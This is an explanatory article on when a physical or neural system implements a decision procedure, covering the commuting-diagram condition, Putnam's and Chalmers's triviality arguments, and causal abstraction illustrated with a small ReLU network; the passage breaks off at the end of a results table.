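# Functional commutation: when a physical or neural system implements a decision procedure

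## What it means to say that a system implements a decision procedure

A decision procedure is an abstract rule that takes inputs, updates internal states and yields a choice. A physical system, such as a brain or a circuit, *implements* a procedure when it carries the procedure out. Functional commutation is one account of when that is true. It requires a map from the system's physical states to the procedure's states such that letting the system evolve and then applying the map always gives the same result as applying the map and then running the procedure.

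Philosophers call the wider question the problem of computational implementation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* separates it from a question about modelling. The fact that a program can simulate a river does not mean that the river runs the program. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an early answer based on mapping in the 1960s. Much of the later debate is about what to add to that answer, because according to triviality arguments, a loose criterion lets nearly every system implement nearly every procedure.

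Several fields need an account of what makes a system implement a procedure. Cognitive scientists who explain a child's success at a task by a computation in her head need to say what would make that explanation true of a brain. People who study artificial neural networks face the same problem, but they can record and overwrite any internal value. *Parasite Features* (2026), for example, compares a network with an algorithm that the network might implement. Some philosophers of mind hold that running the right program is enough for having a mind. David Chalmers (1996) points out in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that if they are right, a criterion for implementation that a rock can meet for every program would imply that the rock has a mind. Under some decision theories, an agent should reason about the output of the algorithm it runs, which assumes that there is a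 fact about which systems run that algorithm.

Few authors use the phrase "functional commutation". *A Theory of Computational Implementation* (Michael Rescorla) treats "implements" and "realizes" as synonyms. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (Wolpert and Korbel, 2025) says that one system "emulates" another. *When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2014) refers to a commuting diagram, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) refers to causal abstraction. The definitions differ in detail, but all compare a physical route with an abstract one.

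### The commuting condition

A decision procedure has a set of states, a set of inputs, an update rule and outputs. The update rule, D, takes the current state and an input and returns the next state. Rescorla's description lists the states, the inputs, the update rule (or transition function) and, where there is one, a privileged starting state. He counts the current output as part of the state. His example is a simple elevator controller with four states (door open or closed, first floor or second) and four buttons. It starts on the first floor with the door open, and a table gives the next state for each combination of state and button. Chalmers lists outputs separately, so each line of the table maps a state and an input to a new state and an output. The choice makes little difference, provided that an implementation must match the outputs too.

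The physical system gets the same treatment. It has physical states, it receives physical inputs, and a rule T gives the physical state that follows. Two maps connect the levels. The implementation map f assigns states of the procedure to physical states, and g assigns inputs of the procedure to physical inputs. The condition is then

f(T(s, x)) = D(f(s), g(x))

for every physical state s that f covers and every permitted physical input x. On the left, the system starts in s, receives x and evolves under T, and f then translates the result. On the right, f translates the starting state, g translates the input, and D works out the next state of the procedure. The equation requires the two results to be identical.

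Mathematicians draw this as a square of arrows. The physical states before and after the step sit at the bottom left and bottom right, joined by an arrow for T. The procedure's states sit above them, joined by an arrow for D. On each side, an upward arrow for f leads from the physical state to the procedure's state. The square commutes when applying T and then f gives the same state as applying f and then D. Horsman and colleagues take this picture from physics, where a researcher with a good theory can calculate an outcome or observe it and get the same answer. They add that in laboratory practice the two answers only have to agree within some tolerance, which can be larger for a student exercise than for the search for a new particle.

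Researchers disagree about what belongs in the bottom corners of the square. Horsman and colleagues put the physical objects themselves there, so they treat the upward arrow as representation rather than a mathematical function. Geiger and colleagues hold that a precise claim that a brain implements something must begin with a mathematical description of the brain, which makes both rows of the square abstract. The equation above follows the second convention, since T is a function, so conclusions drawn from it about the real system are only as reliable as T's description of that system.

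The map f can be many-to-one. Many arrangements of electrons may correspond to a single state of the procedure, and f can leave out some physical states, such as those in which the circuit has melted. The system does not need inputs. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) examines whether the fixed rule F that updates a moving droplet's position, velocity, phase and wave memory implements an abstract rule G. Wolpert and Korbel let the physical and abstract systems share one clock, but note that a more elaborate definition could let one step of the procedure take a different amount of physical time.

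The designer of a digital computer chooses the map f before building the machine. Nobody chose a map for the brain, so scientists have to infer or impose one. Wolpert and Korbel stress that the same physical process can implement a different computation under a different map.

### A worked example: counting evidence

For example, a decision procedure might count evidence. Its states are the whole numbers from −2 to +2, and it starts at 0. A positive signal adds 1 to the count and a negative signal subtracts 1. The procedure outputs "accept" at +2 and "reject" at −2, and after either decision the count stays fixed.

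The circuit that might implement the procedure stores a voltage, which starts at 0 millivolts (mV). A positive pulse adds 10 mV and a negative pulse subtracts 10 mV. A latch freezes the voltage and lights a green lamp once the voltage reaches 15 mV, or a red lamp once it falls below −15 mV. The map g pairs each pulse with the signal of the same sign. The map f divides the voltage by 10 and rounds to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded up. It covers voltages from −25 mV up to, but not including, 25 mV.

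Two positive pulses take the circuit to 10 mV and then to 20 mV. Under f these are 1 and 2, and two positive signals take the procedure from 0 to 1 to 2. The square holds at both steps, and the green lamp comes on when the procedure's output is "accept". The square also holds in general. Adding 10 mV to a voltage always raises the rounded value by 1, whether the circuit started from 10 mV or from 13 mV, and removing 10 mV lowers it by 1. With five counts and two kinds of signal, the procedure's table has ten entries, and the circuit matches all of them, including the four in which a decided count stays the same.

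Now suppose that 60 per cent of the stored voltage leaks away before each pulse. No voltage is stored before the first pulse, so nothing leaks and the pulse raises the voltage to 10 mV. Before the second pulse, 6 mV leak away, and the pulse raises the remaining 4 mV to 14 mV, which f rounds to 1. The procedure is at 2 after two pulses, so the square does not commute.

| Positive pulses so far | Procedure's count | Sound circuit | Leaky circuit |
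|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 mV, count 0 | 0 mV, count 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 mV, count 1 | 10 mV, count 1 |
| 2 | 2 (accept) | 20 mV, count 2 | 14 mV, count 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 20 mV, count 2 | 15.6 mV, count 2 |

The leak does more than delay the green lamp until the third pulse. Both 10 mV and 14 mV correspond to a count of 1, but another positive pulse takes the circuit from 10 mV to a count of 1 and from 14 mV to a count of 2. So no update rule on these five counts, D or any other, can match the leaky circuit under this f. Wolpert and Korbel exclude such cases by assuming that physical states with the same abstract state always move to physical states that also share an abstract state.

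With a different f, however, the leaky circuit might still implement the procedure. Because less than half of the old voltage survives each pulse, every history of pulses up to the moment the latch closes leaves a different voltage. The sign of the voltage gives the latest pulse. Undoing that pulse's 10 mV and dividing the result by 0.4 gives the voltage before it, and repeating these steps until the voltage is 0 recovers the whole history. A map that recovered the history this way and then counted the signals would give the right count every time, although the lamp would still come on late or not at all. Most people would object that such a map does the counting itself. Wolpert and Korbel observe that researchers very often require that no real computation be hidden in the map, but almost never state this requirement.

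### Why matching outputs, or one run, is not enough

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines a task as a function from inputs to outputs, and an algorithm as a hypothesis about how a system solves the task. Many algorithms can solve the same task, so comparing inputs with outputs is not enough to identify the algorithm, although it would be much simpler than examining the states in between.

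A lookup table illustrates the gap. Suppose that a device has four switches, one for each of four successive signals, and that an operator sets all four before pressing a button. Working through the evidence counter by hand for the sixteen possible settings gives "accept" for six, "reject" for six and no decision for four. An engineer can wire these answers into the device, and it will then agree with the counter on every sequence of four signals. But no part of the device holds a running count. It does nothing between the signals, so it has no state for f to map to "1 after the first signal".

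Chalmers compares two machines that output zero whatever number they receive. One simply outputs zero, while the other first works out laboriously whether the number is prime. It would be odd to say that anything which implements the first thereby implements the second. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block defines a general thesis of this kind: two systems could be exactly alike in all their actual and potential behaviour and still differ in the information processing that produces it.

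The difference also affects running time. A laptop that sorts a list by selection sort takes time roughly proportional to the square of the list's length. With mergesort the time grows much more slowly, though both methods return the same sorted list. André Curtis-Trudel uses this example in *Computation in Context* to show that claims of implementation serve to explain what a system does. Saying that the laptop runs selection sort explains why it is slow only if it is not also running mergesort.

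Some lookup tables are harder to exclude than the one with four switches. A table that received signals one at a time, and moved to a different entry for each history of signals, would have a state after every signal. A map could send each entry to the count for its history, and the square would commute. Chalmers found a result of this type troubling, which is one reason he later required more structure than a single undivided state.

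A single observed run is weaker evidence still, even when an observer records every internal state. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a rock that warms through four temperatures in the morning sun. If the first and third temperatures are labeled "0" and the second and fourth "1", the rock goes through 0101, like a device that flips between 0 and 1 at each step. But if the same rock starts at the first temperature in the evening, it may well cool down instead. The leaky circuit also passes a one-run test if the run is short enough, because after one positive pulse it is at 10 mV, as it should be.

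Chalmers calls what such a run captures a trace of the procedure. A run of two positive signals tests only two of the evidence counter's ten table entries. To implement the procedure, a system must also conform to the entries it never uses. The condition is therefore counterfactual, because it concerns what the system would do if it were in a given state and received a given input. Rescorla's definition is also counterfactual. The equation above expresses the condition with the words "for every", since s and x range over all the covered states and permitted inputs, including those that never occur.

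### Changing an input and changing an internal state

An experimenter can find out what a system would have done in two ways. She can change its input and let everything downstream respond, or she can leave the input alone, set an internal state to a chosen value and let the rest of the system run. The second method, an intervention on an internal state, can produce situations that no input would.

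Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small circuit that has four inputs, each 0 or 1. One internal variable is 1 when the first two inputs are equal, and a second is 1 when the last two are equal. The output is 1 when the two internal variables agree. The circuit is also a candidate account of how a child might judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. With all inputs at 0, both internal variables are 1, and so is the output. Changing the fourth input to 1 makes the last two inputs unequal, so the second internal variable and the output both become 0. Forcing the second internal variable to 0 while every input stays at 0 also makes the output 0, but it puts the circuit in a state it could never reach by itself, because the last two inputs are equal and the second internal variable should be 1. Forcing a variable also cuts it off from its usual causes. If the second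 internal variable is held at 1, changing the fourth input no longer affects the output.

The same experiment can be done on the evidence counter. An experimenter sends the sound circuit one positive and one negative pulse, which returns it to 0 mV, then charges it from outside to 10 mV and sends one more positive pulse. The voltage reaches 20 mV and the green lamp lights. The matching change in the procedure sets the count to 1 after two signals that cancel, and the next positive signal then leads to "accept". The device with four switches can't be tested this way, because it has no count to change.

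Pulses of 10 mV, starting from 0 mV, will never bring the sound circuit to 13 mV, so an experimenter who only sends pulses learns nothing directly about how it behaves at that voltage. The commuting condition still applies there, because f assigns 13 mV a count of 1. A circuit that behaved correctly at every multiple of 10 mV but misfired at 13 mV would fail the condition.

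## The view that matching causal structure across all inputs is enough

According to one family of theories, the commuting condition is sufficient for implementation. A system implements a procedure if its physical states cause one another in the pattern the procedure prescribes, for every state and input. Its material and its users' purposes are irrelevant. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, calls the core of this idea the Standard Position and says it is appealing because it gives clear conditions for implementation that don't refer to anyone's beliefs or interests. Cognitive scientists need that independence because they hope to explain minds by the computations that brains perform, and the explanation would be circular if computation itself depended on what somebody thinks.

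Putnam's answer from the 1960s, which philosophers now call the simple mapping account, requires less. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, whenever the system is in a physical state that maps to one state of the procedure, it must go on to a physical state that maps to the next. This condition applies only to states the system actually enters. In 1988 Putnam turned against the account, arguing that almost anything satisfies it.

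### Putnam's theorem

Putnam's theorem, in its main form, is the claim that every ordinary open system, meaning one that its surroundings can affect, implements every finite-state automaton without inputs. A finite-state automaton is a procedure with finitely many states, and when it has no inputs, each state has exactly one successor.

Chalmers sets out Putnam's proof for an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Putnam considers a physical system, such as a rock, from 12:00 to 12:07. Over those seven minutes the automaton should go through the sequence ABABABA, one state per minute.

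The proof's only physical premise is that the rock is never in exactly the same total state twice, where a total state specifies the rock in full detail. Putnam argues that radiation from some natural clock reaches every ordinary object and leaves it slightly different from one moment to the next. Chalmers suspects that signals from several sources might sometimes cancel out, but he accepts the premise because a theorem about all systems that never repeat a total state would be striking enough.

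We can divide the seven minutes into one-minute intervals. Let s₁ be the set of all total states that the rock passes through from 12:00 until just before 12:01, let s₂ be the set for the next minute, and so on up to s₇. Because the rock never repeats a total state, no two of these sets overlap. Let f assign A to every total state in s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇, and B to every total state in s₂, s₄ and s₆. Under f, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA.

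The premise about repetition is essential because, if the rock returned during the second minute to a total state it had occupied in the first, f would have to assign both A and B to that state and would no longer be a function. Apart from this premise, the construction doesn't depend on rocks or on this automaton. For a different automaton, one can list the sequence of states it would go through, assign the first set to the first state and the second set to the second state, and group the sets that receive the same label.

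Some critics object that f changes over time. Chalmers replies that it does not, because the clock times only pick out the sets, and each total state keeps the same label permanently. He also does not rely on the objection that "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" is an unnatural grouping, because he thinks no one has an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

John Searle argued for a similar conclusion in 1990 with less machinery. The wall behind him, he claimed, was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. A typical wall contains more than 10²⁵ atoms, so the claim has some plausibility, but Sprevak thinks that one could reasonably ask Searle to show that the pattern exists. Williams (2023), in *Implementation and Interpretation*, likewise notes that Searle gives no way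 of finding the map. Putnam's proof does supply a recipe, which makes it the more serious threat. (Sutter and colleagues later proved a theorem about arbitrary maps on neural networks.)

### Runs that did not happen

Putnam's grouping of states is a legitimate function, and the rock does go through ABABABA under it. But the fact that B followed A each time does not imply that being in A makes the rock go into B.

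Putnam tried to justify that inference by arguing that a being who knew the rock's state at one moment, the laws of nature and everything that would reach the rock from outside could work out all its later states. Chalmers objects that the being is not allowed to use information about later outside influences, because the state in one interval is supposed to settle the state in the next by itself. If a lorry passes at 12:03 and shakes the rock, the rock's total states from then on may well lie outside all seven sets, in which case f gives them no label.

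The commuting equation shows the same fault. The rock's next state depends on its surroundings as well as its present state, so no rule T gives the next state from the present state alone. If we treat the surroundings as an input, x, the equation must hold for every permitted x, but Putnam built f to fit only the surroundings the rock actually had between 12:00 and 12:07.

Another problem arises when an automaton has states that the run never visits. Suppose that the automaton's table also has C leading to D, and D leading to A. Nothing in the rock's seven minutes is labelled C or D, so half of the table corresponds to nothing in the rock. This fault doesn't show in ABABABA, because that run uses every entry in its automaton's table. It doesn't show under the simple mapping account either, because "whenever the rock is in C, it goes into D" is true of a rock that is never in C.

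Putnam anticipated the appeal to counterfactuals and objected that they depend on vague judgements about how similar one possible world is to another. Chalmers answers that the conditionals he needs involve no such judgements, because they concern all situations, or perhaps most, in which the system is in a given state, however remote from the actual one. He compares them to the law of gravity, which would not be a law if it held only between 12:00 and 12:07 today.

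Chalmers's own definition therefore requires much more than the simple mapping account. It amounts to the commuting condition plus three requirements: the map must reach every state of the procedure, the outputs must match, and each physical state and input must reliably cause the next state, however the system reached its current one. He calls the resulting if-then statements, one for each entry in the procedure's table, strong conditionals.

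Two strong arguments support this definition. It excludes Searle's wall, which almost certainly would not respond to keystrokes or to a changed internal state as WordStar requires, and no observer can change that by interpreting the wall differently. It also distinguishes a procedure from a record of one run. Chalmers points out that a wind-up toy or a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he does without being a cognitive system, because neither could have gone through a different one. Tim Maudlin has objected that unrealized possibilities cannot matter to conscious experience, but Chalmers's point about what a procedure is does not depend on any view about consciousness.

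### Clocks, dials and input memories

Chalmers then argued against his own definition. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which is any part that reliably passes through an unending series of new states whatever happens around it. Suppose it also contains a dial, which is any part, such as a mark on the surface, that stays in whatever state someone puts it in.

These two parts are enough to implement the automaton in which A leads to B, B to A, C to D, and D to A. The map assigns a state of the automaton to each combination of clock state and dial setting.

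| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | A | B |

Each time the clock advances, the system moves one cell to the right, and the label there is always the correct next state. If the dial is at 1, the system never enters C or D. But if someone had set the dial to 2 at the start, the system would have gone through C, D, A and B, as the table requires. An automaton with more unvisited states needs only more dial settings. So every strong conditional is true, and a system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that has no inputs.

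Chalmers traces the problem to the use of automata without inputs. Such an automaton consists only of one or more sequences of states, each leading into a loop, and a clock with a dial has enough structure to implement one. Computer scientists rarely use these automata, and nobody should expect one to describe a mind.

When an automaton takes inputs, its next state can depend on the input as well as the current state. The evidence counter at 0 must go to +1 after a positive signal and to −1 after a negative one, while a clock moves to the same next state after either. Regrouping the clock's states does not help, because that one next state would need both labels. Putnam's weaker theorem for automata with inputs and outputs fails for the same reason. He claimed that any system with the right outputs for its inputs implements the automaton, whatever happens inside, but his construction again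 covered only the inputs that the system had actually received.

The weaker theorem holds with a small addition to the system, an input memory. Chalmers defines this as a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, such as a strip that keeps a separate mark for each input. The map assigns to each record the state the automaton would be in after that sequence. A dial again covers the states that no sequence reaches from the start. Each further input adds one mark to the record, and the map already assigns the right state to the longer record. The lookup table that moves to a new entry after each signal is a system of this type.

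As a result, a device that only outputs zero but has a dial and an input memory implements the laborious prime tester that always outputs zero. Chalmers calls this counterintuitive and adds that "it seems that we are stuck with it". By the same reasoning, anyone who behaves as you do and carries a video camera and a dial implements every automaton that would produce your behaviour. Functionalism, the view that mental states depend on a system's functional organisation, then comes close to behaviourism, the view that only behaviour counts.

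He also gives an argument that does not involve a camera. By a standard result in automata theory, two automata that always give the same outputs for the same inputs both implement the same simpler automaton, which also gives those outputs. If a mind depends only on the simplest automaton that accounts for a system's behaviour, then any two systems that behave alike have the same mental life. Someone who rejects this conclusion must either reject that premise or stop describing minds with automata of this sort.

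### Separate parts for separate components

Chalmers took the second approach. A finite-state automaton's state is a single label with no parts, whereas a computer's memory has cells and a brain has neurons. He therefore introduced the combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list of components. Each component has its own rule for determining its next value from the whole list and the input. A system implements this automaton only if it has a distinct physical region for each component and the strong conditionals hold for every combination of values.

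In a small example, two components, P and Q, each hold 0 or 1 and swap values at every step. If we describe this as an ordinary automaton with the four states 00, 01, 10 and 11, a clock and a dial implement it. They do not implement it under the combinatorial description, which requires that an experimenter be able to change what stands for Q without touching what stands for P, and then find the change in P one step later.

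Without the demand for separate regions, anything that implemented the four-state automaton would also implement the combinatorial one. A map could define each component over the state of the whole system, so that P = 1 was the group of physical states labelled 10 and 11, and Q = 1 was the group labelled 01 and 11.

Input memories also fail if each region keeps only its own record. Altering the record in Q's region doesn't affect the next record in P's region, although P's next value is supposed to be Q's old one. Chalmers did find a system that passes, in which each region copies the contents of all the regions and the input at every step. P's new record then contains the entire previous state, so a map can give it whatever value the rule requires. With three components, the records triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. Such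 a system would outgrow the known universe within a fraction of a second of brain activity. Chalmers concludes that no realistic system can pass this way. He still thinks the definition should exclude such systems, perhaps by requiring one uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the wording to others.

The appeal to size works only for long runs. The medical physicist Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, describes a one-step, tabletop cheat. Weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grams sit beside a scale, with a separate spot on the pan for each. The weights on the pan represent the digits of a binary number, and the pointer shows their total, from 0 to 15. The map assigns "prime" to the pointer positions 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, and "not prime" to the rest. With the weights of 1, 4 and 8 grams on the pan, the pointer goes to 13, which maps to "prime". Although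 the scale only adds, the answer is right for all sixteen combinations, including those that nobody tries, and every component has its own region.

A defender of Chalmers can reply that each further weight doubles the number of positions the pointer must distinguish, and that a single step is far simpler than a mind. This fairly defends his conclusion about minds, which concerned complex automata. It gives less support to a general criterion of implementation, because an entire decision procedure may consist of one step from evidence to choice. Sprevak also argues that Chalmers's account does not block the triviality arguments.

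Requiring separate regions also excludes some systems that do compute. Chalmers mentions virtual memory, where a computer moves a stored value from place to place and tracks it with a pointer. According to Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint*, Chalmers acknowledged in 2012 that the requirement rules out some reasonable implementations along with the trivial ones. Mallah objects more generally that a definition of computation should apply to any system that has states and laws, and that it is far from obvious what "a different region of space" would mean for a mathematical model without space in it.

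### Changing what counts as input and output

On the account so far, a system's behaviour limits what it can implement. For example, a rock with an input memory still lacks the outputs of a chess program. In 2009 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued that this limit is weak, because changing a system's interface with the world can give it almost any behaviour. He calls this interface the transducer layer, which in humans includes the retina and the muscle fibres.

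His example is a bucket of water that sells Coke. The procedure is that of a simple vending machine that charges 15 cents and takes 5- and 10-cent coins. It has three states, for 0, 5 and 10 cents of credit, and it does nothing, releases a Coke, or releases a Coke and 5 cents in change. Customers drop each coin into the bucket in the same way. Each coin puts the water into a state it has never been in before and sends out a ripple that is also new. A designer who knew the water's dispositions in enormous detail could list the ripple that would follow each possible sequence of coins and build a device that releases a Coke on exactly the right ripples. For sequences of up to three coins, the bucket has fifteen possible states. The map assigns six to "no credit", four to "5 cents" and five to "10 cents", and every conditional holds for the period the designer planned for.

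Williams lays out the premises of the full argument, which is about minds. For any sufficiently complex system, there could be another that differs from it only in its transducer layer and has a human being's inputs and outputs. According to the simple mapping account, this second system has the human being's functional organisation, so according to functionalism it also has the human being's mental states. But changing the transducers cannot by itself create or destroy a mind, so the original system, which might be a bucket of water, already had one.

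The premise about transducers is open to doubt. Replacing a retina presumably leaves a mind in place, but the bucket's device does much more than a retina. For runs of twenty coins, it must distinguish more than a million ripples, one for each possible sequence, whereas the vending machine's table has six entries. The water stores the inputs, and the device acts as a lookup table. If the device counts as part of the system, the example reduces to the one Chalmers had already conceded for undivided states.

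Schiller replies more directly that two physical states should count as the same computational state only if one could replace the other without disrupting the system's behaviour or requiring a change to the transducer. A vending machine meets this condition. It has no credit left whether it has received three 5-cent coins or a 10-cent coin and a 5-cent coin, and the next customer would notice no difference if the physical state from the first case replaced the one from the second. In the bucket, Schiller argues, the swap would lead to different ripples, so the designer would have to build a new device.

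The bucket may not fail in this way, because the device responds to the ripple itself. If the water were in the three-coin state after only two coins, the next coin would produce a ripple that a long enough list already contains, and the device would respond correctly. The swap certainly goes wrong at the end of the list, because a designer who planned for three coins has no entry for a ripple that only a fourth should cause. Schiller's test therefore detects a system that behaves correctly only for a planned number of inputs, but it may not detect one for which that number is very large. It also compares states only within one system, since a logic gate made of tin cans and string could never replace one made of silicon.

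Godfrey-Smith's remedy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, is to require that the physical states behind one computational state resemble one another. The bucket's fifteen states do not fall into three natural groups, so the bucket does not meet this requirement. The remedy faces the difficulty Chalmers raised about unnatural states, because someone has to say which resemblances count.

Combinatorial-state automata do not settle the dispute. Schiller notes that Godfrey-Smith gives an almost identical argument against them. One possible reply is to require that every physical version of one component work with every physical version of the others. Half of the water from one history, combined with half from another, would then have to sell Coke correctly. But read strictly, this requirement may also rule out systems that age. Schiller compares them to a jigsaw puzzle that slowly soaks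 up water. The pieces may still fit if they all swell together, but a swollen piece will not fit among dry ones.

### Limits on what a physical part may reveal

Mallah argues that in each of the false implementations, the map sorts combinations of values into the right answers, while the physical system only keeps those combinations available. He therefore replaces the requirement for separate regions with limits on information that prevent the map from using the combinations.

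One rule is that the physical states that map to a component's present value, together with the system's dynamics, must not allow someone to work out more about the earlier values that determined it than the present value alone would. The scale breaks this rule because someone can tell exactly which weights are on the pan from a pointer at 13, but not from the answer "prime" alone. Chalmers's copying system and Godfrey-Smith's bucket also break it, since both preserve the entire history.

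Another rule is that the physical variables behind one component must not reveal the current values of the others. This is meant to rule out maps that present one physical variable as several. Suppose a variable A runs from 0 to 15 and a later variable depends on it in some simple way. Someone could describe A as four binary digits and choose which digits stand for each value of A so that the simple dependence looks like a test for primes.

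Taken literally, the rule about the past would disqualify real computers. A vending machine's lever never returns to exactly the same position, so its precise position may depend slightly on earlier coins. Mallah therefore allows a range of neighbouring physical values to be treated as a single value when applying the rule, provided they all map to the same formal value. The sound version of the evidence counter then passes, because each count has one unbroken range of voltages. The scale still fails, because its positions fall into eleven ranges that alternate between "prime" and "not prime", and anyone who knows that the pointer is in the range containing only 13 can still work out all the weights.

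The same test applies to the leaky circuit, whose voltage preserves the history of its pulses. Two positive pulses leave it at 14 mV, and a negative pulse then takes it to −4.4 mV. The procedure has already accepted before the negative pulse, so a map that recovers the history and does the counting must assign +2 to both voltages. Voltages between them, such as 6 mV, belong to other counts, so the two lie in separate ranges. Knowing the range is enough to tell whether the last pulse was negative, which can't be determined from a count of +2. Mallah's rule therefore excludes a map that does the counting itself.

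The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes a related condition from Anderson and Piccinini (2024). A physical state must reveal neither more nor less about the course of the computation than the abstract state it maps to. The rock that warms in the sun fails this condition because its temperature shows whether a "1" is the first or the second in the sequence, which the abstract state does not.

The strongest objection to Mallah's rules is that they reject too much, and he agrees that they are sufficient for a legitimate map rather than necessary. In a grid of lamps with exactly one lit, for example, a map might take the lit lamp's column as one component and its row as another. Both depend on all the lamps, so the rule about the present forbids the map, although rows and columns are plainly features of the grid. Mallah therefore adds an exception called inheritance, which lets a component that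 depends only on the column ignore the information the lamps carry about the row. A second exception, transference, covers a program that stores a picture as one long sequence in memory but finds each point by two coordinates. The sequence may then count as a two-dimensional grid, because the program's own rules treat it as one. Each exception restores some of the freedom in mapping that the rules removed. Mallah acknowledges that anyone who allows transference must check that trivial systems do not again count as performing complex computations, and he supports transference with examples rather than a general proof.

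## The same view stated with interventions on internal variables

Chalmers's definition requires each component of a procedure to have its own region of the physical system. Geiger and colleagues keep his idea that a system implements a procedure by mirroring its causal structure, but they define that structure by what happens when someone overrides one of the system's internal variables. They also let a component correspond to something more abstract than a region of space. This freedom is necessary for trained neural networks, because a single neuron often contributes to several things at once.

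### Causal models and exact transformations

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a function that determines its value from the values of other variables. The same-or-different circuit described earlier is an example. Its inputs are A₁ to A₄, its internal variables are B₁ for the first pair and B₂ for the second, and its output is C. Running a model M means computing the values in order, from the inputs to the output, and Run(M) is the complete list of resulting values.

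An intervention changes one or more of these functions. The simplest kind, a hard intervention, replaces a function with a constant. Giving the circuit an input is a hard intervention, because the input variables have no causes inside the model and stay at 0 unless somebody sets them. M_i stands for the model M after intervention i.

Now take a detailed model L, such as a neural network, and a simpler model H, such as the circuit. An exact transformation consists of two maps. The map τ turns a complete setting of L's variables into a complete setting of H's variables, and the map ω turns interventions on L into interventions on H. They must satisfy

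τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. On the left, an experimenter intervenes on the detailed model, runs it and translates the result. On the right, she translates the intervention, performs it on the simpler model and runs that. Every setting of H and every intervention on H must also have at least one counterpart in L.

This is the commuting condition with interventions in place of inputs. In the evidence counter, we can give the voltage a separate variable for each moment. Suppose an experimenter sets the voltage before a pulse to s and the pulse to x. The next voltage is T(s, x), which τ translates as f(T(s, x)). ω translates her intervention into setting the count to f(s) and the signal to g(x), so the procedure's next count is D(f(s), g(x)). Like the original equation, the formula requires f(T(s, x)) = D(f(s), g(x)). When a state has several parts, the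 formula also covers experiments that override one part and leave the others to follow their own rules.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, introduced exact transformations for a different purpose, to determine when two causal models at different levels of detail describe the same system. One model might track every molecule in a gas, and the other only its temperature and pressure. Their models include chance, so their formula compares probability distributions, whereas the one above compares single results. They drew the condition as a commuting diagram, and *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) summarizes it as requiring that interventions and transformations commute. They also required ω to preserve which interventions include others. If removing two light bulbs includes removing the first, the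 translation of the double removal must include the translation of the single one.

Their example of a failure comes from medicine, where researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and got conflicting results from their experiments. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds that have opposite effects on the disease, so two diets could raise the total equally and still change the risk in opposite directions. A model that contains only the total cannot be an exact transformation of one that contains both kinds, and the leaky circuit had the same fault under its original map.

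### Grouping variables

Beckers and Halpern (2018) argued in *Abstracting Causal Models* that an exact transformation can still relate models that most people would consider significantly different. In probabilistic models, a well-chosen probability distribution can hide a difference. Also, ω is chosen separately from τ, so someone can pair up interventions in whatever way makes the formula true. Beckers and Halpern proposed a series of stricter definitions, in most of which τ determines ω. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) uses one of these for the same reason.

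They expected constructive abstraction to be the most useful definition in practice. It assigns each variable X of the simpler model a group of variables in the detailed model, and no two groups overlap. For each group, a map π_X turns the group's values into a value of X. Together, these maps determine both τ and ω. Geiger and colleagues use a version in which some detailed variables can be left out and only interventions that set whole groups are permitted.

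An example from Beckers and Halpern shows why it matters to intervene on whole groups of variables. A detailed model contains 99 voters and two advertisements that may influence them. A simpler model replaces the voters with the vote totals of three groups of 33. Running an advertisement is the same intervention in both models. But forcing the third voter to vote in favour has no clear counterpart in the simpler model, because the group's total also depends on the other 32 voters. Setting all 33 votes in a group does have a counterpart, because it fixes the group's total.

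The groups have much the same role as the separate regions in Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata.

### A network that implements the circuit

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a network of thirteen variables: four inputs, two hidden layers of four and one output. Each hidden value and the output pass through a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into 0. With H for the first hidden layer, K for the second and Y for the output, the network's equations are:

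- H₁ = ReLU(X₁ − X₂) and H₂ = ReLU(X₂ − X₁)
- H₃ = ReLU(X₃ − X₄) and H₄ = ReLU(X₄ − X₃)
- K₁ = ReLU(H₁ + H₂ − H₃ − H₄) and K₂ = ReLU(H₃ + H₄ − H₁ − H₂)
- K₃ = ReLU(H₁ + H₂) and K₄ = ReLU(H₃ + H₄)
- Y = ReLU(K₁ + K₂ − 0.99K₃ − 0.99K₄)

Each network input corresponds to the circuit input with the same number. H₁ and H₂ together correspond to B₁, and their map gives 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. H₃ and H₄ correspond to B₂ in the same way. Y corresponds to C, and its map gives 1 if Y is 0 or less and 0 otherwise. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the circuit.

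H₁ and H₂ are both 0 when the first two inputs are equal, and exactly one of them is 1 when the inputs differ. The sum H₁ + H₂ is therefore 0 if the pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and the same holds for H₃ + H₄ and the second pair. The rest of the network depends only on these two sums, so there are four cases to check.

| First pair | Second pair | H₁ + H₂ | H₃ + H₄ | Y | Network's answer after mapping | Circuit's answer |
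|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

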